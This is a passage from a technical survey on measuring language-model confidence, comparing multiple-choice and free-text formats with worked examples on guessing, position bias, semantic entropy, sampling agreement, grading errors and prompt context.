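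Confidence also depends on whether a candidate's score is the sum or the average of its tokens' log-probabilities. If the four sentences in the Hinton example have ten tokens each and differ only in the name, averaging divides the differences between their scores by ten, and Hinton's share drops from 0.75 to 0.29. Kissling and colleagues saw this effect in one model, opt-1.3b, whose confidence never exceeded 0.5 with averaging.

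Renormalization also works on stated confidence. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2026) hypothesizes that models are suggestible, meaning that they tend to accept claims they encode little about. Its method has the model generate its own distractors, then uses the model's stated confidence in them to correct its confidence in the answer. Suppose a model, asked about each name separately, states 0.93 for Hinton, 0.70 for Sugeno, 0.50 for Hopfield and 0.20 for Kohonen. Dividing Hinton's 0.93 by the total of 2.33 gives 0.40, so the original figure would mostly have measured the model's tendency to agree.

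### What guessing does to accuracy and AUROC

A model that can answer 35% of four-option questions without guessing, and guesses at random on the rest, will average 51% accuracy. If it can rule out two wrong options on each remaining question before guessing, it will average 68%.

Guessing also limits how well any score can separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose this model's confidence is 1 when it can answer without guessing and 0.25 when it guesses blindly. In the open-ended format, where its guesses all fail, its AUROC is 1.00. With options, about a third of its right answers are lucky guesses, which have the same confidence as its wrong answers. Its AUROC therefore falls to 0.84, even though its confidence still perfectly separates guesses from other answers.

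To find out how much of a gain goes beyond luck, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, subtract what blind guessing would give. With *k* options, an accuracy of $A_{MC}$ with options and $A_{FT}$ in free text, the excess is

$$E=\Bigl(A_{MC}-\frac1k\Bigr)-A_{FT}\cdot\frac{k-1}{k}$$

If the model above scored 60% with four options, *E* would be 0.60 − 0.51 = 0.09. The paper calls this exploitation, a loaded name because a person who recognizes the right answer on seeing it would also have a positive *E*.

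*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) recommends scoring language models with some of the methods schools have long used to discourage guessing. Negative marking deducts points for wrong answers and lets test-takers leave questions blank. With a penalty of a third of a point, a blind guess among four options scores zero on average. Probability scoring asks test-takers to assign a probability to every option. Both methods reward a model for recognizing what it doesn't know, but negative marking works only if the model will leave questions blank, which models almost stop doing when options are listed.

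### SimpleQA with and without options

Chhikara tested nine models on the SimpleQA questions with and without listed options, and asked each for an answer and a stated confidence. Listing options raised accuracy and lowered ECE for every model. Chhikara took the idea from the psychological finding that people become less overconfident if they first consider alternatives, and concludes that explicit options help recalibrate the models' confidence.

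We can check that reading against the published figures. If a model is overconfident in every bin, ECE is average confidence minus accuracy, so average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. The last two columns of the table use this relation. If some bins are underconfident, the true average is lower than this sum.

| Model | Accuracy, no options | Accuracy, options | ECE, no options | ECE, options | Implied confidence, no options | Implied confidence, options |
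|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 47% | 0.750 | 0.320 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 65% | 0.612 | 0.165 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 73% | 0.450 | 0.037 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-70b | 13% | 56% | 0.760 | 0.239 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 7% | 50% | 0.631 | 0.285 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

GPT-4o-mini's implied confidence hardly changed while its accuracy rose by 39 points. Across all nine models, accuracy rose by 38 to 45 points, while changes in implied confidence ranged from a 9-point fall to a 9-point rise. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore narrowed mostly because accuracy rose. If the options had made the models reconsider, their confidence should have dropped consistently.

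GPT-4o-mini's ECE improved by 0.43. Blind guessing alone would have raised its accuracy from 8% to 31%, which accounts for 0.23 of the improvement. The further rise in accuracy to 47% accounts for 0.16, and the fall in confidence for only 0.04.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that they were most overconfident on hard tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. Anything that makes a test easier, including a list of options, should therefore reduce overconfidence and may eventually turn it into underconfidence.

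That may have happened on Chhikara's easiest dataset, TriviaQA. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 90% to 96% with options, but its ECE got slightly worse, from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated its confidence, but that can't fully explain the ECE. At 96% accuracy, 100% confidence on every answer would give an ECE of only about 0.045, so the rest must come from bins in which GPT-4o was underconfident.

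Unattempted questions complicate the comparison. Without options, GPT-4o left 8% of the SimpleQA questions unattempted, and the small model Gemma-2-9b left 33%. With options, these shares fell to 0.02% and 1.8%. Chhikara's accuracy figures seem to cover all 4,326 questions and treat unattempted ones as not correct, while the counts of questions on which options helped or harmed seem to leave out those unattempted without options. GPT-4o gained about 1,656 correct answers with options, but the number of questions on which options helped, minus the number on which they harmed, is only 1,432. The 341 questions that GPT-4o hadn't attempted without options could account for the difference of 224.

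It is unclear from the paper's definition of ECE whether unattempted questions are included. Excluding them would make little difference for GPT-4o-mini, raising its implied confidence without options from 0.83 to 0.84. For Gemma-2-9b, excluding them would mean comparing two-thirds of the questions in one format with nearly all of them in the other.

The same counts show that listing options can turn right answers into wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini got about 366 questions right without options, and it got 109 of those (about 30%) wrong when options were listed. GPT-4o lost 9% of its right answers. Chhikara reports GPT-4o-mini's losses as only 6% of its changes between right and wrong, because another 1,644 answers changed from wrong to right. The simple model of guessing, in which a system knows with options whatever it knows without them, describes GPT-4o-mini poorly.

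When given options, GPT-4o corrected 64% of the questions it had attempted and got wrong without them, and GPT-4o-mini corrected 45%. Both rates are well above the 25% expected from random guessing. Some of these corrections may have occurred because the model's first answer, such as a wrong date, wasn't on the list and it had to choose another. The confidence it then states is about a different answer, so comparing average confidence across formats doesn't show how confidence in a given answer changes.

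### Clues in the options

Raman and colleagues tested how much the options reveal about the answer by showing them to 27 models without the question. Most models did better than chance, and Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before answering, scored 13 percentage points above chance. On PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physical tasks, all but one of the reasoning models scored above 80%. The options in such datasets hint at the answer, for instance when only one describes something sensible.

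With the question restored, models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered in free text. Reasoning models worked out an approximate answer and picked the nearest option in only about 23% of the cases where the options turned a wrong answer into a right one. A strict program graded the free-text answers, so some of the gap may come from correct answers that it marked wrong.

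Raman and colleagues also replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct", which was the right choice a quarter of the time in four-option questions. When models saw only the options, this change cut the reasoning models' lead over the other models from 12.6 points to 5.3. Reasoning models chose the new option 56% of the time, apparently because they often treated the task as a trick question in their written reasoning. Without the question, the models were partly predicting what a test-writer would do.

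Harder distractors didn't reliably fix the problem. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam-style benchmark MMLU, has ten options per question instead of four. After correction for the number of options, most models gained less accuracy from its options alone than from MMLU's. But reasoning models gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than other models did from MMLU's. These experiments measured accuracy, not confidence.

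Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, measured the confidence of four models that accept audio, using questions about recordings with and without listed options. On the four benchmarks used in both formats, average accuracy fell from 57.6% with options to 36.6% without. Averaging the published AUROCs over these benchmarks gives 0.74 with options and 0.68 without for the entropy of the first token. For the entropy of ten sampled answers (semantic entropy in the open-ended format), the average AUROC fell less, from 0.71 to 0.70.

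The AUROC was higher with options, even though lucky guesses should have lowered it. One possible explanation is that options let a model express its whole choice in one token, while the first token of a free answer may just be "The". Errors in grading free text may also explain the gap. The questions also differed slightly. Grace and Wang dropped those that make no sense without options, including 1,181 of the 5,000 in one benchmark, but their accuracy figures with options still cover the full sets.

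On AQUA-Bench, accuracy instead rose from 49.9% with options to 59.4% without them. On some of its questions, the right response is that the recording doesn't contain the answer. Grace and Wang suggest that models can say this more easily in free text. However, the open-ended prompt for those questions also included a hint that the model could decline to answer, which may have helped as much as the format did.

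Their most revealing test removed the question but kept the options. Accuracy fell only from 57.7% to 54.2%, and the AUROC of the top token's probability fell by 0.010. Removing the recording instead lowered accuracy by 17.8 points and AUROC by 0.108. If the options are "a dog barking" and "a car horn", a model can match them to the recording without seeing the question. Its confidence then reflects how well one of the options fits the sound. That usually predicts whether the answer is right, but it isn't confidence about the question, and a model given only the question and the recording has no options to match.

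### Position bias

The order of the options matters in practice. On AQUA-Bench, the option for declining to answer is normally E. When Grace and Wang moved the right answer through all the positions, the model Audio Flamingo 3 chose it 54.5% of the time when it was at A to D and 19.7% of the time when it was at E. They suggest that earlier reports of models failing to recognize unanswerable questions may partly reflect a bias against the letter E.

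Such a preference can change both the model's confidence and its answer. Suppose the content of the options alone would give Hinton 0.40, Sugeno 0.30, Hopfield 0.20 and Kohonen 0.10, but the model favours the letter A, with a weight of 0.40 against 0.20 for each other letter. Multiplying content by letter weight and renormalizing gives Hinton 0.57 at A. If every option moves down one place and the last moves to the top, Hinton is at B and gets 0.36. In the rotation that puts Sugeno at A and Hinton at D, Sugeno gets 0.46 and Hinton 0.31, so the model's answer changes. Hinton's average probability over all four rotations is 0.39, close to the 0.40 based on content alone.

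Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, measured how often answers change in this way. They rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions and counted a flip whenever a model did not choose the same content in every rotation. GPT-4.1 mini flipped on 20% of the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 23%, Qwen2.5-7B on 31% and Llama-3.1-8B on 55%. On easier science questions, the rates ranged from 6% to 30%. These models all ran at temperature zero, which is meant to remove random variation, so repeating a question in one fixed order would miss most of this instability.

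Their other measure is the standard deviation, in percentage points, of accuracy across the positions of the right answer. It is higher when a model does better with the right answer at some letters than at others. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 5.6 to 0.8 when the prompt asked for reasoning, but the flip rate stayed at about 53%. A model can favour A on some questions and D on others, so the preferences cancel in the average while individual answers remain unstable. A dataset-wide correction for letter preference wouldn't help in that case, because each question needs its own rotations.

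Hanna and Feng removed the order of the options altogether by having models score each option from 0 to 100 without seeing the others, then took the highest-scoring option as the answer. Three of the four models overwhelmingly gave multiples of five, so options could tie. For Llama-3.1-8B, a tie-break decided whether the answer counted as right on 21% of the MMLU questions. All four models also did worse on questions with options such as "all of the above", which make no sense alone.

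### From content to letter

A model that answers with a letter has to both choose an option and produce the matching letter. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked for these steps inside two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. They used 2,365 school science questions and 100 trivial ones answerable from the prompt alone, such as "This object is white. What color is this object?"

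They first trained a probe on the science questions to predict, from the hidden state at the line break after each option, whether the model will choose that option. In the middle and later layers, the probe also perfectly separated the options in the color task. The models therefore evaluate each option, in some form, as they read it.

Another probe predicted which of the four options the model would choose. The probe already worked well in the middle layers at the line break after the last option, before the model had reached the word "Answer". At the tokens of "Answer: (", it worked only in the later layers.

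This leaves open whether the early signal represents the letter or the content. An ordinary list can't separate the two, because A is always first. Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but kept the texts in order, so the first option might be labeled C, and tested the same probe without retraining it. At the end of the options, the probe could still find the position of the chosen text in the middle layers, but could no longer predict its letter. Close to the answer, it could predict the letter but not the position. This supports a two-stage account in which the model selects a text soon after reading the list and binds it to a letter only when it is about to answer.

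A probe shows only that information is present, and the model may not use it. To test for use, Wong and colleagues applied activation patching. One runs the model on an original prompt and on an altered one with a different right letter or text, copies part of the hidden state from the original run into the altered one, and checks whether the original answer comes back. They measured the effect as

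$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{altered}}}{\ell_{\text{original}}-\ell_{\text{altered}}}$$

where ℓ is the model's raw score for the original answer letter. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the score. When they copied only the part of the state that the winner probe reads, the effect was negligible at the end of the options and rose sharply at the opening bracket just before the letter. So the patching confirms the late stage directly. The early signal exists, but it doesn't control the letter by itself.

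Patching at the line breaks after single options gave less clear-cut results. Copying the first probe's direction to the option with the same letter could restore the answer (0.87 and 0.75 in Llama, 0.45 and 0.38 in Qwen), but copying it to the option with the same text had almost no effect or a negative one. Something tied to the letter is therefore present well before the answer.

In tests that copied the entire state after swapping two texts, matching by text worked better in Llama (0.70 against 0.18), but matching by letter worked better in Qwen (0.91 against 0.71). The order of the two stages seems fairly well established for these two models and this prompt layout, but how cleanly text and letter separate seems to depend on the model.

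A model usually chooses the right option on easy questions, so testing these probes on them gives little evidence about cases where the chosen and right options differ. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 59% of the time and the probe for the right option was right 80% of the time. On MMLU's science and mathematics questions, that probe was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the model.

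Park and colleagues conclude that models often encode an answer they fail to give. If so, a model can assign a low probability to the letter of the right answer and still have a clear internal signal for that answer.

I am less sure of this for TruthfulQA than for benchmarks with fewer shortcuts.

Raman and colleagues cite a finding by Alexander Turner and Mark Kurzeja that a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no rules, can score almost 80% on TruthfulQA without using the questions. A probe trained on the right answers could learn the same shortcuts. The problem may also affect BBQ, a social bias test on which the probes had large advantages too. About half of its questions have "undetermined" as the right answer, and a probe can learn that pattern from its training labels even if the model never used it.

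### What a letter probability mixes together

If selecting and naming are separate steps, one can write the probability of a letter as a sum over the texts the model might have selected:

$$P(\text{letter})=\sum_j P(\text{select text } j)\;P(\text{letter}\mid \text{text } j \text{ selected})$$

This is a simplification, since the patching results suggest that the steps overlap, but it shows why a letter's probability is hard to interpret. Suppose one model selects Sugeno with probability 0.81 and always gives the correct letter for the option it selects. Another selects Sugeno with probability 0.90 but gives the correct letter only 90% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other letters. Both give Sugeno's letter a probability of 0.81, although the first model is less sure of the answer and the second is worse at using letters. Having both write out the name instead could reveal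 this difference.

The selection term depends on the information the model has about Sugeno, how plausible the other options are, and any clues that let it rule them out. The naming term includes both mistakes in matching letters to option texts and a general bias toward some letters.

Rotating the options among the letters and averaging each answer's score across the rotations reduces the effect of letter preferences. Replacing the distractors shows how much the score depends on which other options are listed, and hiding the question shows how much the model can infer about the answer from the options alone. Rotation can't remove these last two effects because it leaves the text of the options unchanged.

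## How writing an answer freely changes token and sampling measures

Without listed options, a model can't favour particular letters or eliminate distractors. It has to choose its wording as well as a fact, so its token probabilities reflect both choices.

### Many wordings for one answer

Suppose a model is 90% sure that Michio Sugeno won the Rosenblatt award. In free text, it writes "Michio Sugeno" with probability 0.30, "Sugeno" with 0.25, "It was Michio Sugeno" with 0.20 and "Michio Sugeno won it" with 0.15. The remaining 0.10 goes to "Geoffrey Hinton". Its most likely response, "Michio Sugeno", has a probability of only 0.30. A model that was 30% sure of Sugeno and always used that wording for him would give it the same probability. If the question were multiple choice, the first model could put all 0.90 on the letter for Sugeno.

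Entropy has the same problem. It is about 1.5 nats over these five strings, but only 0.3 nats of that comes from the choice between Sugeno and Hinton, and the rest comes from the choice of wording.

When a question has four options, researchers can read the model's whole probability distribution over them. Testoni and Calixto (2025) point out in *Mind the Gap* that the number of possible free answers grows exponentially with their length, so researchers can't list them all. Instead, they score the one answer the model wrote or draw a sample of answers.

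### Short and long answers

A model asked who won the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award might answer "Michio Sugeno" or "The 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award went to Michio Sugeno." Suppose the name takes three tokens, with probabilities 0.50, 0.98 and 0.95 in both answers. The sentence adds nine tokens: "The" at 0.40, because the model often starts with the name instead, and eight more at 0.90 each.

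| Summary | Short answer (3 tokens) | Sentence (12 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-likelihood | −0.76 | −2.52 |
| Product of probabilities | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Geometric mean (length-normalized) | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Least certain token | 0.50 | 0.40 ("The") |

The model gives the name the same probability in the short answer and in the sentence. Even so, the product of the token probabilities is six times smaller for the sentence, and their geometric mean is slightly higher. The least certain token in the short answer is part of the name, while in the sentence it is a stylistic choice.

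If the model is nearly guessing and the first token of the name has a probability of 0.05, the geometric mean becomes 0.36 for the short answer but 0.67 for the sentence, because the sentence's predictable words raise the mean. The lowest token probability is 0.05 in both, so here it is a better warning that the model is nearly guessing.

Length normalization therefore replaces one length effect with another, a risk that *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) also notes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends raw probabilities for short answers and normalized ones for long answers, but the choice made only small, inconsistent differences in its own tests. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) scored the full text of options with models that take images. Both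 normalization and a correction by Holtzman and colleagues helped when the right option was shorter and hurt when it was longer. The correction subtracts the log-probability an answer has without the question, so that common phrases don't score higher just for being common.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is meant to remove the effect of wording. To compute it, one samples several answers, say ten, and groups them by meaning. The grouping usually relies on a natural language inference model, which predicts whether one statement entails another (whether the second must be true if the first is). In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), an answer joins an existing group if it and the group's representative entail each other, and otherwise starts a new group. "Michio Sugeno" entails "a Japanese researcher", but not the reverse, so these two answers go into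 separate groups.

The last step is to compute the entropy over the groups $C_k$, where $\hat p(C_k)$ is the share of answers in each:

$$SE=-\sum_k \hat p(C_k)\,\log \hat p(C_k)$$

Suppose six of the ten answers name Hinton, two name Sugeno, one names Hopfield and one names Kohonen. Then

$$SE=-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1+0.1\ln 0.1)=1.09\text{ nats}$$

Some versions weight the groups differently. The version described in *Semantic Energy* (2025) sums the sequence probabilities of the answers in each group and divides by the total for all samples. Length then matters again, because a group of short answers gets more weight than a group with the same number of long ones.

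The maximum entropy depends on the question format. Ten free answers can all differ, so their maximum is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. With four options, there are at most four groups, so the maximum is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The same 1.09 nats is therefore 47% of the maximum for free answers and 79% for four options. Dividing by the maximum doesn't make the scores comparable, because the maximum for free answers depends on the number of samples. A model that guesses evenly among four names would score 100% of the maximum with options, but only about 60% in free text with ten samples, and less with twenty.

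Grouping by meaning seems to help with ranking. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. The average AUROC across the models was 0.74 for entropy over strings, 0.73 for its length-normalized form and 0.77 for semantic entropy.

### What wrong grouping does

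In the example, suppose the inference model splits the six Hinton answers into groups of three, two and one because of their wording. The entropy rises from 1.09 to 1.70, and sampling agreement falls from 0.6 to 0.3. If the model instead merges the two Sugeno answers with the six Hinton ones, the entropy falls to 0.64 and sampling agreement rises to 0.8.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a real case of splitting. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model kept answering Canberra but added invented details, such as a wrong region or made-up statistics. A short answer doesn't entail the extra claims in a longer one, so the answers fell into separate groups and the entropy was near its maximum, even though almost all of them agreed on the capital. The paper's remedy was to extract a short answer from each sample before grouping. That works for a question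 with a short answer, but in an explanation the details may be what matters.

Inference models also merge some answers wrongly. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 pairs of merged answers and found that 8% of the merges were clearly wrong. Its main results use exact string matching, which avoids such merges but puts paraphrases in separate groups. Language models can also group answers. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which they were about 94% accurate on short factual questions, with splitting up wordy refusals as the most common error.

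Answers to some questions can be grouped in several valid ways, at different levels of abstraction, as *Calibrated?* (2026) notes in its study of medical questions. The study prompts a model to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, so ibuprofen and naproxen could form one group. A researcher who cares about the exact drug would want two groups. The writer of a multiple-choice question makes this decision when writing the options.

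Even with perfect grouping, a model that keeps repeating one false answer gets a low semantic entropy, as *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) notes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that this matters on TruthfulQA, where models often repeat popular misconceptions. With five samples per question, the maximum semantic entropy is 1.61, but the average was 0.06 for right answers and 0.12 for wrong ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58.

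### Two ways to estimate agreement

The share of the largest group is also a biased estimate of how often the model would give that answer in the long run. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a calibration measure, Sem-ECE, with two estimators of this long-run share. The first picks the most frequent answer among all the samples and uses its frequency in those same samples as the confidence. The second picks the most frequent answer in one half of the samples and uses its frequency in the other half.

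If a model answers Hinton 60% of the time and Sugeno 40%, the larger count in a sample of ten averages 6.5, so the first estimator averages 0.65. This is too high because an answer that is overrepresented by chance is more likely to be picked. The second estimator removes this bias by measuring the picked answer's frequency in another ten answers. But Sugeno, whose true share is only 0.40, is sometimes the more common answer in the first ten, so the second estimator averages about 0.55. If the split is 90 to 10, Hinton is almost always picked and both estimators average 0.90.

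For *n* samples, the expected gap between the estimators is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}\;\varphi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{p/n}}\right)$$

where Δ is the difference between the long-run shares of the top two answers, *p* is their sum and φ is the standard normal density. In the 60–40 example this gives 0.10, which matches the direct calculation. The gap is largest when the top two answers are equally likely.

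Wang, Xiao and colleagues therefore propose the gap as a sign of a hard question. However, the gap shows only that the model is divided between its leading answers, so it can miss questions that the model consistently gets wrong. If the model wrongly answers Hinton every time, both estimators give 1 and there is no gap.

The paper tested five commercial models on SimpleQA and two other sets of difficult questions, with 50 answers per question. The held-out estimator had a lower ECE than the same-sample one in all 15 combinations of model and question set, by 0.006 to 0.020. Part of this advantage may be an artefact, because the models were overconfident and an estimator that underestimates confidence will therefore look better calibrated. According to the paper's theory, the held-out ECE for moderately close questions is lower but further from the ECE that unlimited samples would give.

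Held-out agreement also beat stated confidence in 12 of the 15 combinations. For GPT-5.4 on SimpleQA, agreement had an ECE of 0.18, compared with 0.52 for stated confidence. However, stated confidence was averaged over all 50 answers, including those that differed from the chosen one, and the researchers counted any answer without a readable percentage as 100% confident. On the same questions, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 48% of the time while its agreement averaged 0.84, and stated confidence had the lower ECE, at 0.20 compared with 0.35 for agreement.

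### Questions with several correct answers

Samples can also disagree because several answers are right, as with the request for a composite number. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares two questions. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model answers "acetaminophen" in 18 of 20 samples, so the confidence in that answer, measured as the share of samples that give it, is 0.9. Asked for an over-the-counter drug for a headache, the model answers "acetaminophen" 6 times and "ibuprofen" 12 times. It is again right in 18 of 20 samples, but the confidence is only 0.3 for acetaminophen and 0.6 for ibuprofen.

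To measure this effect, they built a set of 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. The questions share templates, such as "Name one person who received" a given award between two years, and a wider range of years gives more correct answers. The results for Llama-3.1-70B were:

| Measure | One correct answer | Six correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Sampling agreement | 51.3% | 35.9% |
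| P(True) | 79.2% | 75.4% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 92.3% |

Agreement fell as accuracy rose. The other two scores fell much less, though stated confidence was so high throughout that it would have been a poor guide anyway. Agreement fell by 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and by 6 for the 8-billion one, probably because the larger model can produce more of the correct answers and alternates among them. When the researchers mixed all four kinds of question, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.80 to 0.75.

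Their remedy is to add up the probabilities of the distinct answers instead of using only the top one. This raised the AUROC on the mixed set to 0.77 without worsening results on questions with one correct answer. It can't work in every case, because a model that gives 0.45 to each of two wrong names would score 0.90.

A multiple-choice version usually hides this problem. If the options for the headache question are acetaminophen and three antibiotics, the model can choose the same option every time. Agreement among its answers then rises from 0.6 to 1, though its knowledge of headaches has not changed.

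### Long answers in science and medicine

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 models. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on graduate-level science. Agreement among ten samples was well calibrated, but stated confidence, P(True), and a method that multiplies together a confidence for each token were not.

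The product of token confidences fails because it shrinks as an answer gets longer. If every token has a confidence of 0.99, an answer of 286 tokens scores 0.06 and one of 2,403 tokens scores about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, so no single threshold could work for both. Stated confidence and P(True) failed because they gave most answers scores near the top of the scale.

Agreement may not work as well for open-ended questions in general. For the multiple-choice datasets, Müller and colleagues showed the model one option at a time and had it reason about whether that option was correct. The samples could disagree only on a yes-or-no verdict, and a model that rejected every option would be right three times out of four. For the arithmetic datasets, they compared final numbers. Answers are very easy to group in both designs, and they say that grouping is harder for fully open-ended answers. One of their main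 summary measures is also the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which could be perfect even if every confidence were 20 points too high.

Testoni and Calixto reached a similar result on 1,810 clinical questions. Semantic entropy did best overall, and the average token probability of long answers did poorly. But their models were given four options and ended each answer with a letter, and the researchers grouped the answers by that letter. Both studies used long answers but still compared them by a choice from a short list or by a single number in the answer.

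### Which measure works best at which length

Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, tested 12 models that take images and found that the best measure depended on the length of the answer. The clearest evidence comes from 218 questions that they asked twice, once with a request for only the final answer and once with a request for a detailed one. Accuracy hardly changed (55.4% and 54.6%), but the AUROCs did:

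| Measure | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy at the least certain token | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The least certain token is likely to be part of the fact in a short answer, but it can be anywhere in a long one. P(True) improved, perhaps because a full answer gives the model more to judge. Even the long answers were much shorter than most in Müller's study, because they were limited to 170 tokens. Some models reached that limit on almost every question.

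Seifi and colleagues also removed the options from two multiple-choice sets and kept the answers short. Accuracy fell from 65% to 36%, while AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 for token entropy and from 0.74 to 0.80 for semantic entropy. Grace and Wang's AUROCs for audio questions, in contrast, were lower without options. Seifi and colleagues conclude that length, not format, determines which measure is best. The rankings fit this conclusion, but they don't show that a score means the same thing in both formats. Semantic entropy had little room to vary with options, since ten samples fell into only 1.4 to 2.3 groups on average, compared with 5.6 for short free answers to other questions.

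How well token entropy performed also depended heavily on temperature. On short answers, its AUROC was 0.75 when the researchers measured it at a temperature of 1, and 0.62 at 0.1, the temperature they used to generate the answers. A low temperature puts almost all the probability on one token, which leaves little variation to measure.

### How the grader enters the result

AUROC and ECE both require each answer to be labeled right or wrong. A program can label a multiple-choice letter almost without error, but the label for a free-text answer depends on the grading method.

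Exact match marks "Professor Sugeno" wrong if the reference answer is "Michio Sugeno". Containment, which checks whether the reference appears anywhere in the answer, accepts longer wordings, but *Not One Belief* (2026) notes that it also accepts an answer that names the right person only to reject them. For example, it would accept "Geoffrey Hinton, not Michio Sugeno". A second language model can judge the answer by its meaning instead. In that study, however, the model judge fell short of the accuracy standard the researchers had set in advance, so they kept containment as their main method.

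According to *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), early work on semantic entropy counted an answer as right if its ROUGE-L score, which measures the overlap of words in order with a reference answer, was above 0.3. In the balanced form of this score, an answer of *L* words that contains a two-word reference gets 4/(*L* + 2), so a correct answer passes at 11 words (0.31) but fails at 12 (0.29).

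The choice of grader can change the results substantially. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), word overlap marked 25.9% of answers to 790 questions correct and left another 36.5% ambiguous, while a model judge marked 54.6% correct. Switching to the model judge raised the uncertainty score's AUROC only from 0.57 to 0.60, but it would have substantially changed any statement about calibration. *MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that changing the threshold for a correct answer can move one confidence measure from first to last place among the measures compared.

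Random grading errors pull AUROC toward 0.5. If half the answers are right and the grader mislabels 6% at random, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.76. That alone could make an uncertainty measure look worse on free-text questions than on multiple-choice questions.

Grading errors related to answer length are more dangerous because they can make a useless score look good. For example, if a model gives 50 short and 50 long answers, with 30 of each correct, a confidence score that is high for every short answer and low for every long one has a true AUROC of 0.50. If the grader wrongly rejects half the correct long answers, the measured AUROC rises to 0.65. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved that a bias shared by score and grader distorts AUROC rankings in this way, and found the effect in tests of eight uncertainty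 measures with seven graders. Language models used as graders had the least length bias.

Model judges are therefore probably the best choice for grading most free answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports 98% to 100% agreement with a human grader, depending on the type of question, and *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found less than 6% disagreement on 100 answers. But *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) found that the same judge can give different labels under different prompts. It also lists questions that no grader could mark reliably, such as who became Prime Minister of Canada "in November last year".

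Liu and colleagues avoid using a grader. They take a multiple-choice question, hide the options, and insert each option in turn as if the model had written it as a free answer. The test-writer has already labelled every option right or wrong, so the labels are free of grader error. The drawback is that this measures confidence in text that someone else worded and the model might never have produced.

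## How the request for confidence changes the reading

A confidence score depends on both the format of the question and how the researcher asks for the confidence or measures it. Studies often change both at once. A researcher who adds options to the Rosenblatt question will usually also replace "give your best guess" with "answer with a letter only", so either edit could explain a change in the score. Ghosh and colleagues note that most benchmarks of stated confidence use a single prompt template, which implicitly assumes that the wording makes no difference.

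### One answer in three contexts

Kim and Kang tested that assumption on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of short questions, which gives 20 combinations. Their prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and computed the answer's token confidence while changing only the text before it.

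Suppose the fixed answer is "Geoffrey Hinton". In the bare context, the user's message is the question followed by "Answer:", and the name opens the model's reply. In another context, "Answer:" moves to the start of the reply. In the "Guess:" context, the user's message is the full confidence prompt and the reply starts with "Guess:", exactly as it did when the model produced the answer. The averages over the 20 combinations were:

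| Context for token confidence | Average token confidence | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| "Answer:" moved to the reply | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| Confidence prompt, then "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |

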